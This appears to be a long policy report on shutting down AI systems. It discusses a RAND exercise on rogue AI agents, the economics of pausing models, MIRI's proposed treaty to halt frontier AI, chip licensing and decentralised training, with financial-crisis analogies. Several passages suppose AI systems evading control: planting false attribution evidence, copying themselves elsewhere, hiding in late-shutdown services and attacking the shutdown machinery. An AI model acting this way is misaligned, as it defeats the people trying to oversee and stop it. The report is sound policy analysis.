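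The participants first learned of a cyberattack that had hijacked self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries were reporting similar attacks. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that the attackers were AI agents that nobody controlled. The agents had spread around the world and begun taking over factories for no known reason.

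In the first half of every session, participants argued over who was behind the attack, because the best response depended on the answer. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter China from moving against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise its forces against China while asking for its close cooperation.

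Reasonable people might wait until they know who is responsible for an attack. Suppose there are two possible attackers, the right response prevents 100 units of damage, and the wrong one adds 100. If both attackers are equally likely, acting immediately achieves nothing on average. Waiting a day to find out allows 20 units of further damage but then prevents 100, for a net gain of 80. Officials would have to be 90 per cent sure who was responsible before acting immediately was as good as waiting. An AI system that could plant false evidence of who was responsible would gain a day each time it did so.

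Some measures make sense whoever the attacker is. Participants mentioned strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. In the calculation, a measure that prevented 30 units of damage from either attacker would be worth taking on the first day.

But the participants did not know enough to carry out even these measures well. They were unsure which machines were vulnerable, whether a coordinated shutdown was possible, or which infrastructure to unplug first, and fell back on the government's general list of critical sectors. They also could not predict how these measures would affect the economy. Many of the machines would belong to private companies or come from foreign manufacturers, whose help the government would need. Fear of further attacks pushed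 participants towards more aggressive, even disruptive, measures, so uncertainty did not always make them hesitate.

Participants naturally wanted to know the attacker's identity, because RAND's designers had withheld it. A discussion among volunteers also cannot show whether any of their choices would have worked. The exercise is better evidence about preparation than about the likelihood of such an attack. Experienced officials looked for a plan to shut down particular systems and concluded that the United States had neither thought one through nor built the capabilities for it. Hugging Face later faced the same uncertainty on a small scale, when it did not know whose agents were attacking it.

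### Who pays for stopping?

Someone who knows what to stop may still have good reasons to leave it running. Suppose a company earns $30 million a day from a model, and its engineers see a 2 per cent chance that the model will do $10 billion of damage unless they switch it off for five days. The expected damage is $200 million and the pause would cost the company $150 million, so society gains from the pause, ignoring the inconvenience to customers. But if the company expects to pay for only a tenth of any damage, its own expected loss is $20 million, so the pause would cost it $130 million more than it saves.

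The fines in the AI Kill Switch Act would narrow this gap but not always close it. A company that defied an order for five days would risk up to $100 million in fines plus its $20 million share of the expected damage, still less than the $150 million it would lose by obeying. A court order, or the prospect of customers leaving after a disaster, might persuade the company to obey. Anthropic obeyed the June order even though it disagreed with it, so companies do not always decide on financial losses alone.

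Competition makes a shutdown more expensive, because customers who move to a rival may not come back. The ten firms in the earlier example faced the same problem. An order to all competitors at once would remove this disadvantage, but the AI Kill Switch Act lets officials act only against the company whose system was involved in an incident.

False alarms give government officials a reason to hesitate, even though they have no sales to lose. Suppose one AI agent in 10,000 becomes dangerous, and a monitor catches every dangerous agent but also flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. Among 10,000 agents, it would flag one dangerous agent and about 100 harmless ones. Each alarm would have only about a 1 per cent chance of being real, so shutting down a flagged agent would be worthwhile only if a dangerous agent would do at least 100 times as much harm as the shutdown.

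After a few false alarms, people may stop responding to real ones. Those who order shutdowns also tend to get more blame for the visible harm of an unnecessary one than credit for a disaster that did not happen. In 1976, American health officials feared an epidemic of swine flu and vaccinated more than 40 million people. The epidemic never came, the vaccine was linked to several hundred cases of a paralysing illness, and the head of the government's disease-control agency lost his job. His decision was defensible on the evidence he had at first, but an official who remembered what happened to him might well wait for more proof next time.

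Milder responses make it easier to act on a doubtful alarm. Suppose an alarm has a 1 per cent chance of being real, and a real one would mean $5 billion of damage. The expected damage is $50 million, so a full shutdown that costs $100 million is not worthwhile. Slowing the model down might prevent half the damage for only $5 million, which saves an expected $25 million and gives engineers time to investigate. This is the best argument for the graded responses in the AI Kill Switch Act. They would help less against an AI system that took the first mild response as a warning and used the time to copy itself elsewhere.

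Engineers in other industries often automate shutdowns so that nobody has to risk their career by ordering one. Feldgoise and colleagues cite refineries and chemical plants, where safety systems halt a process when they detect hazardous conditions. A refinery's owner has a strong reason to install such a system and keep it switched on, because an explosion would destroy the refinery. An AI company may have less reason to do so, because most of the damage could fall on other people. A company may also disable an automatic safety system if its false alarms are embarrassing, as Uber did with its automatic brakes.

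### Lehman Brothers and AIG

The harm done by stopping something also depends on who is connected to it. In September 2008, American authorities let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail and rescued the insurer AIG the next day.

Lehman Brothers, an investment bank with about $600 billion in debts, filed for bankruptcy on 15 September after officials failed to find a buyer. Its collapse quickly hurt people who had never dealt with it. The Reserve Primary Fund, which ordinary investors considered as safe as a bank account, had put a little over 1 per cent of its money into Lehman's debt. On 16 September it announced that its shares, which were supposed to stay at a dollar, were worth 97 cents. Investors rushed to withdraw money from similar funds, which many companies relied on for short-term loans, and within days the US Treasury had to guarantee the funds. Lehman was also party to about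 900,000 derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, and untangling its affairs took more than a decade.

AIG, an insurance company, had sold banks more than $400 billion of protection against losses on certain investments. If it had gone bankrupt, banks around the world would have lost that protection at the same moment, while markets were panicking over Lehman. On 16 September the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion in return for nearly 80 per cent of the company. Government commitments to AIG eventually reached about $180 billion, although the government got back more than it had paid out.

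Many people thought AIG deserved to fail, and the authorities had just shown that they could let a large company close. But they rescued AIG because its closure would have hurt everyone else. They might protect an AI company for the same reason if its models ran hospitals, payment systems and power companies, however badly those models behaved.

Lehman and AIG differed in ways that make the comparison imperfect. Federal Reserve officials have said that they could not legally lend to Lehman because it lacked adequate collateral, whereas AIG could pledge its profitable insurance businesses. The economist Laurence Ball argues that Lehman had enough collateral. The order of events also mattered, because Lehman's bankruptcy made another failure more dangerous than it would have been a week earlier. If a first shutdown proves insufficient, officials may therefore find a second one harder to order.

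### What carried on in 2020

During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments took the rare step of restricting activity almost everywhere at once. Le Quéré and colleagues (2020), in *Temporary reduction in daily global CO₂ emissions during the COVID-19 forced confinement*, estimated that daily global carbon dioxide emissions in early April 2020 were 17 per cent below the 2019 average. Regions that produced nearly nine-tenths of the world's emissions were under some form of restriction by then, yet about five-sixths of daily emissions continued.

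Aviation emissions fell by about 60 per cent and surface transport emissions by 36 per cent, but emissions from power generation fell by only about 7 per cent. People who stayed at home still needed light, heat and food, and governments exempted the services that provided them. Emissions for the whole year fell by about 5 per cent and returned to roughly their earlier level in 2021.

No government imposed these restrictions to cut emissions, and one trying to do so would have chosen different targets. Closing a coal-fired power station, for example, cuts emissions more than keeping its customers at home. But the figures show that very severe restrictions on people can leave most of an industrial process running, because much of it supports things that nobody is willing to give up. If governments ordered a general halt to AI, they would probably exempt hospitals, electricity grids and armed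 forces. As these come to use more AI, a larger share of AI activity would continue under the exemptions.

### A dependence that takes years to undo

American companies may be creating this kind of dependence on Chinese open-weight models. The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) that the Republican chairs of two House committees published a warning about the trend on 20 November. They found that large companies and startups, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were adopting these models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise. The chairs consider this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years.

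Nobody in China can withdraw a model that an American company has already downloaded, so this dependence differs from the one that Fable 5's customers discovered in June. But if somebody found a serious flaw or a hidden backdoor in the model, every company that had adapted it and built products around it would have to replace its own copy, and many might postpone the work or quietly keep using it.

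The chairs want restrictions on these models, which gives them a reason to stress how hard the models would be to remove. Some of Fable 5's customers switched to another model within days, but they had had the service for only three days and had not spent years adapting it. Replacement time probably varies a great deal between companies. The chairs recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models as an alternative, but nobody could recall copies of the American models either.

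### Making a shutdown bearable

Organisations can reduce their dependence on AI before an emergency. A hospital that keeps a second supplier and staff who can work without AI can cope with losing its usual model. ITPro reports a similar argument in Britain, where people who welcomed the effort to protect national security said firms should also rely less on foreign technology. Participants in RAND's exercise wanted backups for finance, food and health care, as well as secure communications that would still work if an AI system had compromised the telephone network.

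Substitutes are useful only if they have room for new customers. If two equal providers share all the work, each must keep half its capacity idle to be able to replace the other. With four, each needs to keep only a quarter idle to cover the failure of any one. Even that is expensive when chips are scarce, and a company that pays for idle chips may lose business to one that does not. A regulator could require every provider to keep a reserve, much as banks are required to hold capital against losses.

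The substitute also has to be different enough to survive the same problem. Switching to another model helps little if both have the same flaw, or if officials need to halt all the most advanced models at once. Older models and manual procedures are safer in either case, but they do less. Staff lose skills they never use, so after a few years they may be unable to carry out a manual procedure.

A staged shutdown avoids cutting everyone off at once. Operators could stop a model's experimental and recreational uses first, then ordinary business uses, and keep the model running in hospitals until a substitute was ready. The AI Kill Switch Act would partly support this approach by asking the secretary to consider backup systems and earlier versions, although it would not require hospitals to prepare. Staging works against a slow or accidental danger, but an AI system that was trying to spread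 could hide in the services that were due to be shut down last.

Banks offer some evidence about how far plans can help. After the 2008 crisis, American law required the largest banks to write "living wills", plans for closing them without wrecking the financial system, and other countries made similar arrangements. Switzerland had a plan for Credit Suisse, but when the bank ran into trouble in March 2023, the Swiss authorities set the plan aside and arranged for a rival, UBS, to buy the bank over a weekend. The finance minister later said that following the plan would have set off an international financial crisis.

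A written plan for shutting down a major AI provider might go unused if officials don't trust it. They would have more reason to trust it if hospitals and payment companies had already switched off the provider's model for a working day and relied on their substitutes.

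## Should the world build a central switch for AI?

Switching off one company's model leaves its competitors free to build the next one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, wants governments to be able to stop the most advanced AI everywhere at once. Its researchers expect companies to build artificial superintelligence (AI far better than people at every kind of thinking) before anyone knows how to control it, and they think the likely result is human extinction.

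*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) divides the plan into two parts. The "Off Switch" is the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure for monitoring and restricting dangerous AI. The "Halt" would use that infrastructure to stop frontier development worldwide, possibly for decades, until researchers had good reason to think they could continue safely. MIRI's *Summary* of the plan suggests that a disaster might persuade governments to call a halt, but cautions that a catastrophe could also come without any such warning.

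Barnett and Scher argue that even people who see no need for a halt should want the ability to call one, partly because the monitoring this requires would also help against terrorism. But the system would have drawbacks even before anyone used it, because a country would have to register its chips and admit foreign inspectors, which would make it easier for other countries to halt its AI development.

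### Four paths

Barnett and Scher compare their plan with three other ways governments might respond to advanced AI, and rate each for four dangers. One of these is "lock-in", in which the world gets stuck with harmful conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship.

| Path | What governments do | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Build shared means of restricting AI, then stop frontier development | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
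| US National Project | The United States races to build superintelligence first and control AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Leave most decisions to companies | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Countries deter one another's projects by threatening to disrupt them | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

In a National Project, the United States would have to stay ahead of China, protect its secrets, avoid a war and learn to control superintelligence while racing to build it. MIRI doubts that winning the race would help, because the superintelligence would end up with the power if the government could not control it.

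Barnett and Scher think Light-Touch cannot last because governments will step in as AI becomes more important to their armies and economies. Events have partly supported this view. In April 2026, MIRI still described the current situation as close to Light-Touch. In June, the US government made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5. By December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a proposed system of government approval before release would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already did.

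Under Threat of Sabotage, each project would have to be secure enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model, but open enough for rival governments to see what it was doing and disrupt it. Barnett and Scher say thinking about this path is still at an early stage.

The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, and they depend heavily on MIRI's view that nobody will learn to control superintelligence in time. Someone more optimistic about that would lower the first rating for both the National Project and Light-Touch. The low ratings for a halt also seem to assume that countries have managed to put one in place. Barnett and Scher list the difficulty of doing so separately, as a drawback.

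### What countries would agree to

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, turn the plan into a draft treaty. The United States and China would lead it and be the first members of its Executive Council. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries made a pact but nobody enforced it elsewhere, a third country might catch up in a couple of years. Six months may now be too long an estimate, since the best open-weight models of late 2026 are only three or four months behind the best closed models.

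The treaty would ban new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Several developers have already used more than the upper limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released for anyone to download in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the treaty would ban repeating that run.

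To enforce these limits, the coalition would have to know where the world's AI chips are. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections. Authorities would track new chips from the factory. Outside monitored sites, nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

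An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. If training runs at half that speed, 16 chips need about two weeks to reach 10²² operations and about four years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with 16 unmonitored chips could therefore secretly exceed the lower limit, but would need more chips to reach the upper one in a reasonable time.

Inspectors would then check what the monitored chips were doing, mainly to tell whether they were running an existing model or training a new one. At first, inspectors would need continuing physical access to the machines. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later do some of this checking, so that owners could use their chips more freely with fewer inspections.

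Counting operations would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of ability fall to a third each year. At that rate, in just over four years, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need only 10²², and anyone could train it without asking permission. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold.

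The treaty would therefore also restrict research that makes general AI more capable or makes violations harder to detect, while exempting specialised uses such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, few enough for governments to check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. The research restrictions are probably the hardest part of the treaty to enforce, because researchers can share an idea in a conversation, and monitoring them becomes less useful as AI systems do more of the research.

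Verification would uncover secret violations but could not stop a country that broke the rules openly or never joined. The coalition would first deny such a country chips and the machines that make them. If that failed, it would use diplomacy and economic sanctions, and after that its members might "disrupt, slow, or impede" the country's project by other means.

At that point the treaty would rely on the same acts as Threat of Sabotage, which Barnett and Scher rate as carrying a high risk of war. Agreed rules and inspections would make members less likely to attack one another by mistake, but would do much less to reassure a nuclear-armed country that had refused to join.

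The halt would have no fixed end. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once researchers had been solving alignment problems for years, experts agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence, and governments had strong controls on misuse. They propose reaching the full treaty in stages, starting with transparency, because they accept that governments are not yet willing to sign it. They also warn that advances in AI could make the treaty's limits less effective.

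### A national version

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to do something similar within the United States. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and immediately pause work on AI systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, ten times the limit in MIRI's treaty. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

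Companies would also have to submit their plans before development and get approval before releasing a system to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The penalties are far heavier than the fines in the AI Kill Switch Act. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar published before introducing the bill, proposes up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that somebody built.

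Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, the Sanders–Casar bill would stop every large American developer at once, without waiting for an incident. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, notes that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all said they would pause development if it outpaced their safeguards. A compulsory pause would make that promise easier to keep, because no developer would lose customers to an American rival.

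But the bill could not bind foreign developers. It would instead require the new department to work with the State Department to seek international agreements. Casar acknowledged that some people in the technology industry opposed a compulsory American pause without such an agreement. A pause of that kind would be like charging only nine of the ten firms in the earlier example and leaving the tenth to profit.

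Defining superintelligence is also difficult. The September summary covered any system that could match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which might already describe some products on sale. The version Stan describes covers "most" domains or tasks, so whether a system qualifies depends on how officials count them. Roll Call also reports a ban on systems with "precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive people. Scher and colleagues note that current models already lie to users despite their developers' efforts, so that ban, read strictly, could cover many of them.

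*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that some employees of leading AI companies support the bill, but that it is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. President Trump told the United Nations that week that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI. Narrower bills may have a better chance. In December, Hashim and colleagues counted three serious proposals for a regulator within the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models without stopping all frontier development.

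### Why chips?

MIRI's plan focuses on chips because they are much easier to control than software or ideas. A few companies, led by Nvidia, design most of the world's AI chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of the advanced ones, and it depends on printing machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. These companies are chokepoints in the strict sense because a government would need many years to replace them.

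Large training sites are also hard to hide because they use so much power. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, put the demand of the largest training runs at well above 100 megawatts, which is about what 80,000 households use. They cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. But 16 H100 chips and their servers draw only about 20 kilowatts, about what 16 households use, so an electricity company would probably not notice them.

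The chip supply chain may not remain a chokepoint. MIRI considers chip controls promising because the supply chain is brittle, but expects them to become much less promising if the chain expands before governments act. China has a strong reason to expand it, since the United States already uses chip controls against Chinese companies.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is an example of such control. Chinese companies had been able to use advanced American chips without importing them, by renting time in data centres in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule aims to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions this way.

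Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies based in China or certain other countries, or to their subsidiaries. Data centres that already provide this service have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for many shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear buyers there will pass them on.

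"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed that accounts for numerical precision. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. At half speed, that many chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in about a month. A Chinese company could therefore rent enough computing to break MIRI's training limit every month without triggering this part of the US rule.

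The two limits differ because they have different purposes. The American government wants to stay ahead in AI, and the rule leaves American developers free to train whatever they like. It also formally abolishes a control on exporting model weights that the Biden administration introduced in January 2025 and the Trump administration had decided not to enforce. Using chips for national advantage could make the treaty harder to agree on, because China may suspect that a global system for tracking chips is another way to hold it back.

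### Chips that need permission to run

Some researchers have proposed chips that stop working unless they regularly receive an authorising signal. A protected part of each chip would accept a digitally signed licence for a certain period or amount of work. When the licence ran out, the chip would slow down or stop until it received another.

This would remove the need to find every machine in an emergency. If the authority stopped issuing licences, hidden chips would stop working along with the rest.

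The length of each licence would determine how quickly chips could be stopped. If chips received 30-day licences at different times, they would run for another 15 days on average after the authority stopped issuing licences, and the last would stop after 30. Daily licences would stop every chip within a day, but a fault or an attack that took the licensing service offline for two days would then also stop every chip that a hospital or a bank relied on.

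The larger problem is that chips already in use lack this feature. Scher and colleagues point out that the chips' owners could refuse to install new control software, and think they could probably defeat remote checks if inspectors did not know where the chips were. A government with a good laboratory might learn to bypass the protected part even on new chips. Licensing would thus be more reliable against companies that bought their chips openly and did not tamper with them than against the hidden state projects that most worry the treaty's drafters.

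### Training over the internet

Controlling chips is easiest when a developer has to put thousands of them in one place. Kryś and colleagues examine two ways to train a model without doing so. In distributed training, one company coordinates a run across several distant data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. A government could still order that company to stop. In decentralised training, many people contribute their own machines and no central body coordinates them.

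Both usually give each site a complete copy of the model and a share of the training data. The sites train separately for a while, then combine what their copies have learned. Older methods needed extremely fast connections because the copies had to synchronise constantly. Newer ones can cut this communication by a factor of up to 500, which makes ordinary internet connections fast enough for some models.

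Sites on different continents trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, and synchronised only once every 38 minutes. At two bytes per parameter, a copy of the model takes up 20 gigabytes and needs nearly three minutes to send over a one-gigabit connection. If the sites sent full copies every 38 minutes, they would spend about 7 per cent of the time waiting. A model with a trillion parameters would take almost four and a half hours to send over the same connection. Compression and faster lines would help, but each site would still need enough memory for a very large model, which rules out most volunteers with home computers.

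By July 2025, companies had used decentralised methods to train models of about 10 billion parameters from scratch. One of these, INTELLECT-1, was trained on about a trillion tokens, or fragments of text. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so INTELLECT-1 needed about 6 × 10²² operations. MIRI's treaty would require approval for a run of that size, but the largest centralised runs of 2025 used several thousand times as many operations.

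Kryś and colleagues report that the decentralised models scored below others of similar size, but their developers were mainly trying to prove that the method worked. Kryś and colleagues are uncertain about the eventual gap in competitiveness, but they expect the largest cloud companies to stay ahead because those companies can adopt any useful new method and apply it to far more chips. Decentralised training changes where the computing happens but does not reduce how much a developer needs, so export controls on chips remain useful.

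A rough calculation suggests which limits are most at risk. In this hypothetical scenario, groups train AI models together across many sites, each with 16 H100s, the most the treaty would let them keep unmonitored.

| Size of training run | Sites needed to finish in three months | Cost of the chips at 2025 prices |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations (MIRI's limit) | 16 | $8 million |
| 10²⁵ operations (the Sanders–Casar threshold) | 160 | $80 million |
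| 10²⁶ operations | 1,600 | $800 million |

These figures assume that every site runs at half its maximum speed. If slow connections halved that speed again, each project would need twice as many sites. A wealthy criminal group could still afford to break MIRI's limit, but assembling 1,600 sites unnoticed would be difficult. Decentralised training therefore makes it much harder to enforce a low limit than to stop a secret frontier project.

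Authorities could look for sites that exchange large amounts of data at regular intervals. Kryś and colleagues think participants could disguise this pattern by synchronising less often. They also think cloud providers would have to share information to detect a training run split between them. The US chip rule addresses part of this problem by adding together data centres that share resources and work as a unified whole.

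When Kryś and colleagues wrote, no training system was fully decentralised, although some developers were aiming for one. In such a system, machines would join without approval, check one another's work and replace any that failed. The same design could run finished models, which would weaken hosting companies' role as the chokepoint they now are for large open-weight models.

### New models and released ones

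MIRI's treaty aims to stop new models but would let people keep using existing ones, including open-weight models they had already downloaded. Scher and colleagues say governments must therefore act before anyone trains a model that is dangerous just to run. Once such a model existed, inspectors would have to control how people used models as well as how they trained them, which would be far more invasive.

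The limit on unmonitored chips would make some released models harder to run in secret. The eight-chip server that can run Kimi K3 has the raw speed of roughly 18 to 20 H100s, so its owner would have to accept monitoring. Smaller models could run on hardware below the limit. Owners could also retrain them for hacking or fraud with fewer than 10²² operations, which would require no approval.

A halt could still help against released models by giving defenders time. If the best hacking model that criminals could download stopped improving, companies could find and fix the flaws it could exploit without facing a stronger model every few months. A halt would help less against biological weapons, which MIRI thinks are easier to make than to defend against.

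### The case against a central switch

An authority that could see every large training run and stop any chip could also use that power for other purposes. It might approve its allies' projects and reject its rivals', or threaten to cut off a country during a trade dispute. The November chip rule is a mild example of a government using control over computing to help its own side.

The regulated companies might also capture the regulator. Officials would depend on the companies for expertise, and a company that already had a leading model could benefit from a halt, because the treaty would let it keep selling that model while barring everyone from training a better one. It might then lobby to prolong the halt long after the danger had passed.

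Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the treaty, but argue that racing ahead is more likely to produce a dictatorship. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, they say, perhaps one to ten people would control the world's most powerful technology. MIRI's view that the first superintelligence probably would not obey anyone weakens this argument. Barnett and Scher also rate the risk of lock-in as medium for both a halt and Light-Touch. MIRI considers the risk relatively low if countries build the system together before one of them gains a decisive lead.

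One argument for spreading AI more widely, cited by Kryś and colleagues, is that people and countries need their own access to capable AI to avoid losing economic and political power. In Kulveit and colleagues' terms, citizens who depended on a few licensed providers might have less influence than citizens with their own models. But wide access would also give more people dangerous abilities, so the choice depends partly on whether misuse or concentrated power is the greater threat.

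A halt would also delay the benefits of AI. Suppose better AI would save a million lives a year, and a halt delayed it by twenty years. During the delay, 20 million people would die whom AI could have saved. If the halt lowered the chance that AI kills all 8 billion people from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, it would save 400 million lives on average. A reduction of just a quarter of a percentage point would save as many lives as the delay lost. But someone who put the original risk at 0.1 per cent would expect even a perfect halt to save only 8 million lives, and so to do more harm than good. The calculation leaves out future generations, which would favour the halt, and the risk of a war over enforcing it, which would count against it.

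Officials could set the limit on AI training too high or too low because, as Scher and colleagues admit, nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. A limit that was too high would permit a catastrophe, and one that was too low would block useful models for no benefit. They prefer a low limit because they consider a catastrophe far worse.

The machinery for a central switch would also be a target. Somebody who stole the keys used to sign chip licences could shut down much of the world's computing, or keep a dangerous system running after the authorities had tried to stop it. Inspectors would see secrets about chips and models that spies would want. An AI system trying to avoid a shutdown would have an obvious place to attack.

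Finally, most people would have little say in how the authority used its power. Scher and colleagues want few countries to have a vote on changes, so the treaty can adapt quickly. At first, only the United States and China would govern it. Other countries would lose the right to build advanced AI under rules they could not change, made by people their voters could not remove. The Montreal Protocol at least paid poorer countries to give up the chemicals it banned. Scher and colleagues suggest offering members security and access to AI infrastructure, which might persuade governments to join without giving their citizens more control.

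### What safeguards could fix

Requiring several governments to authorise a shutdown would reduce the danger from any one of them. Suppose five governments hold keys, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of trying to misuse its key over some period. If each could act alone, the chance of at least one attempt would be 41 per cent. If three had to act together, the chance that at least three would try would be below 1 per cent. A thief would also have to steal three keys instead of one.

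The same rule makes it harder to act in an emergency. If each government has a 70 per cent chance of accepting the evidence in time, there is an 84 per cent chance that at least three of the five will do so. If all five had to agree, the chance of success would be only 17 per cent. These figures assume that the governments decide independently, but governments put pressure on one another and the same false evidence could mislead them all.

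Scher and colleagues also suggest limiting the authority's powers to a narrow purpose. A treaty could, for example, let inspectors look for large training runs but forbid them to read users' data. But the limits on unmonitored computing may have to tighten over time. If research continued despite the ban and the computing needed for a given ability kept falling to a third of its previous level each year, the limit of 16 unmonitored chips would have to drop to about five after one year and about two after two years. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous, and say it would be wrong to monitor them.

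An expiry date would prevent a halt from continuing just because nobody had ended it. Governments would have to renew the halt, and could demand evidence that it was still necessary. But either the United States or China could then end it by refusing to renew it, and both might stockpile chips as the date approached. The Sanders–Casar pause ends when a condition is met instead of on a set date, so Congress could extend it indefinitely without a vote by never giving the new department enough money to hire its staff.

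These safeguards work best against theft, hasty decisions and abuse by a single government. They would not recover the benefits lost during a halt or give the public a vote on it. Shared keys would offer little protection if all the governments holding them wanted to use the system against their own citizens.

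## What can be done without a central switch?

Financial markets have no central switch, but each exchange can halt its own trading, and many do so automatically. AI researchers have proposed similar local limits for AI agents, along with common rules for agents with different owners. Economists suggest ways to make risky activities less profitable, and disaster researchers look for ways to reduce the damage when something goes wrong. These measures would leave power spread among many parties, although most still need somebody to enforce them.

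### A five-second pause

On 6 May 2010, US shares lost roughly $1 trillion in minutes and recovered most of it almost as quickly. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official reconstruction by the staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

At 2:32 pm Eastern time, with prices already volatile and buyers scarce, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis track the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The company used a program that sold at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

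*Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) explains that these sales raised the trading volume, which made the program sell faster. High-frequency traders, whose computers can buy and sell many times a second, bought many of the first contracts. But they and other short-term traders never held more than about 6,000 between them and soon sold contracts on, often to one another. This raised the volume without bringing in buyers who wanted to keep the contracts. If each contract sold in one minute leads to more than about eleven contracts of trading, a target of 9 per cent adds more than one contract to the next minute's sales.

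Some traders bought cheap E-minis and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. By 2:45:28, buyers' outstanding orders for E-minis had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of their level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds, as it was designed to do when a chain of automatic orders would otherwise move the price by more than six index points, roughly half a per cent. During the pause, traders could place, change or cancel orders, but not trade. An auction then set a new starting price, after which the price held steady and soon began to rise.

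The fund company's program kept selling until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. If the pause caused the recovery, it gave buyers time to return without anyone identifying the seller or stopping the program. A single episode can't prove the pause caused the recovery, since prices might have recovered anyway.

The pause did not cover individual shares, which continued to fall. Many firms had set their own trading systems to pause after sharp price movements. Each firm's pause was a sensible precaution, but together the pauses removed buyers when they were most needed. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices that differed by at least 60 per cent from those at 2:40. By 3:08 most prices were close to normal, and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

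The official report blamed a large automated sale in a market already short of buyers, and concluded that a pause in trading can give people time to reconsider and programs time to adjust. In *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a futures commissioner, Chilton (2010) said there was "no one culprit". US authorities later charged a trader, Navinder Sarao, and said his fake orders had contributed to the crash, but some finance researchers think it highly unlikely that he caused it.

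### When people see the halt coming

Vereckey recounts in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that US exchanges introduced circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987. In 2010 a market-wide halt required a 10 per cent fall, which the May crash did not quite reach. Regulators then added pauses for individual shares and lowered the market-wide threshold. Under rules published by the SEC, a fall of 7 or 13 per cent in the S&P 500 halts trading for 15 minutes, except late in the day, and a fall of 20 per cent closes the market until the next day.

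A known threshold for halting trading can hasten the selling it is meant to interrupt. Traders who expect a halt may sell early, while they still can, and their sales push the price closer to the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) built a model in which volatility and trading rise sharply as a halt approaches, and found market data that supported it.

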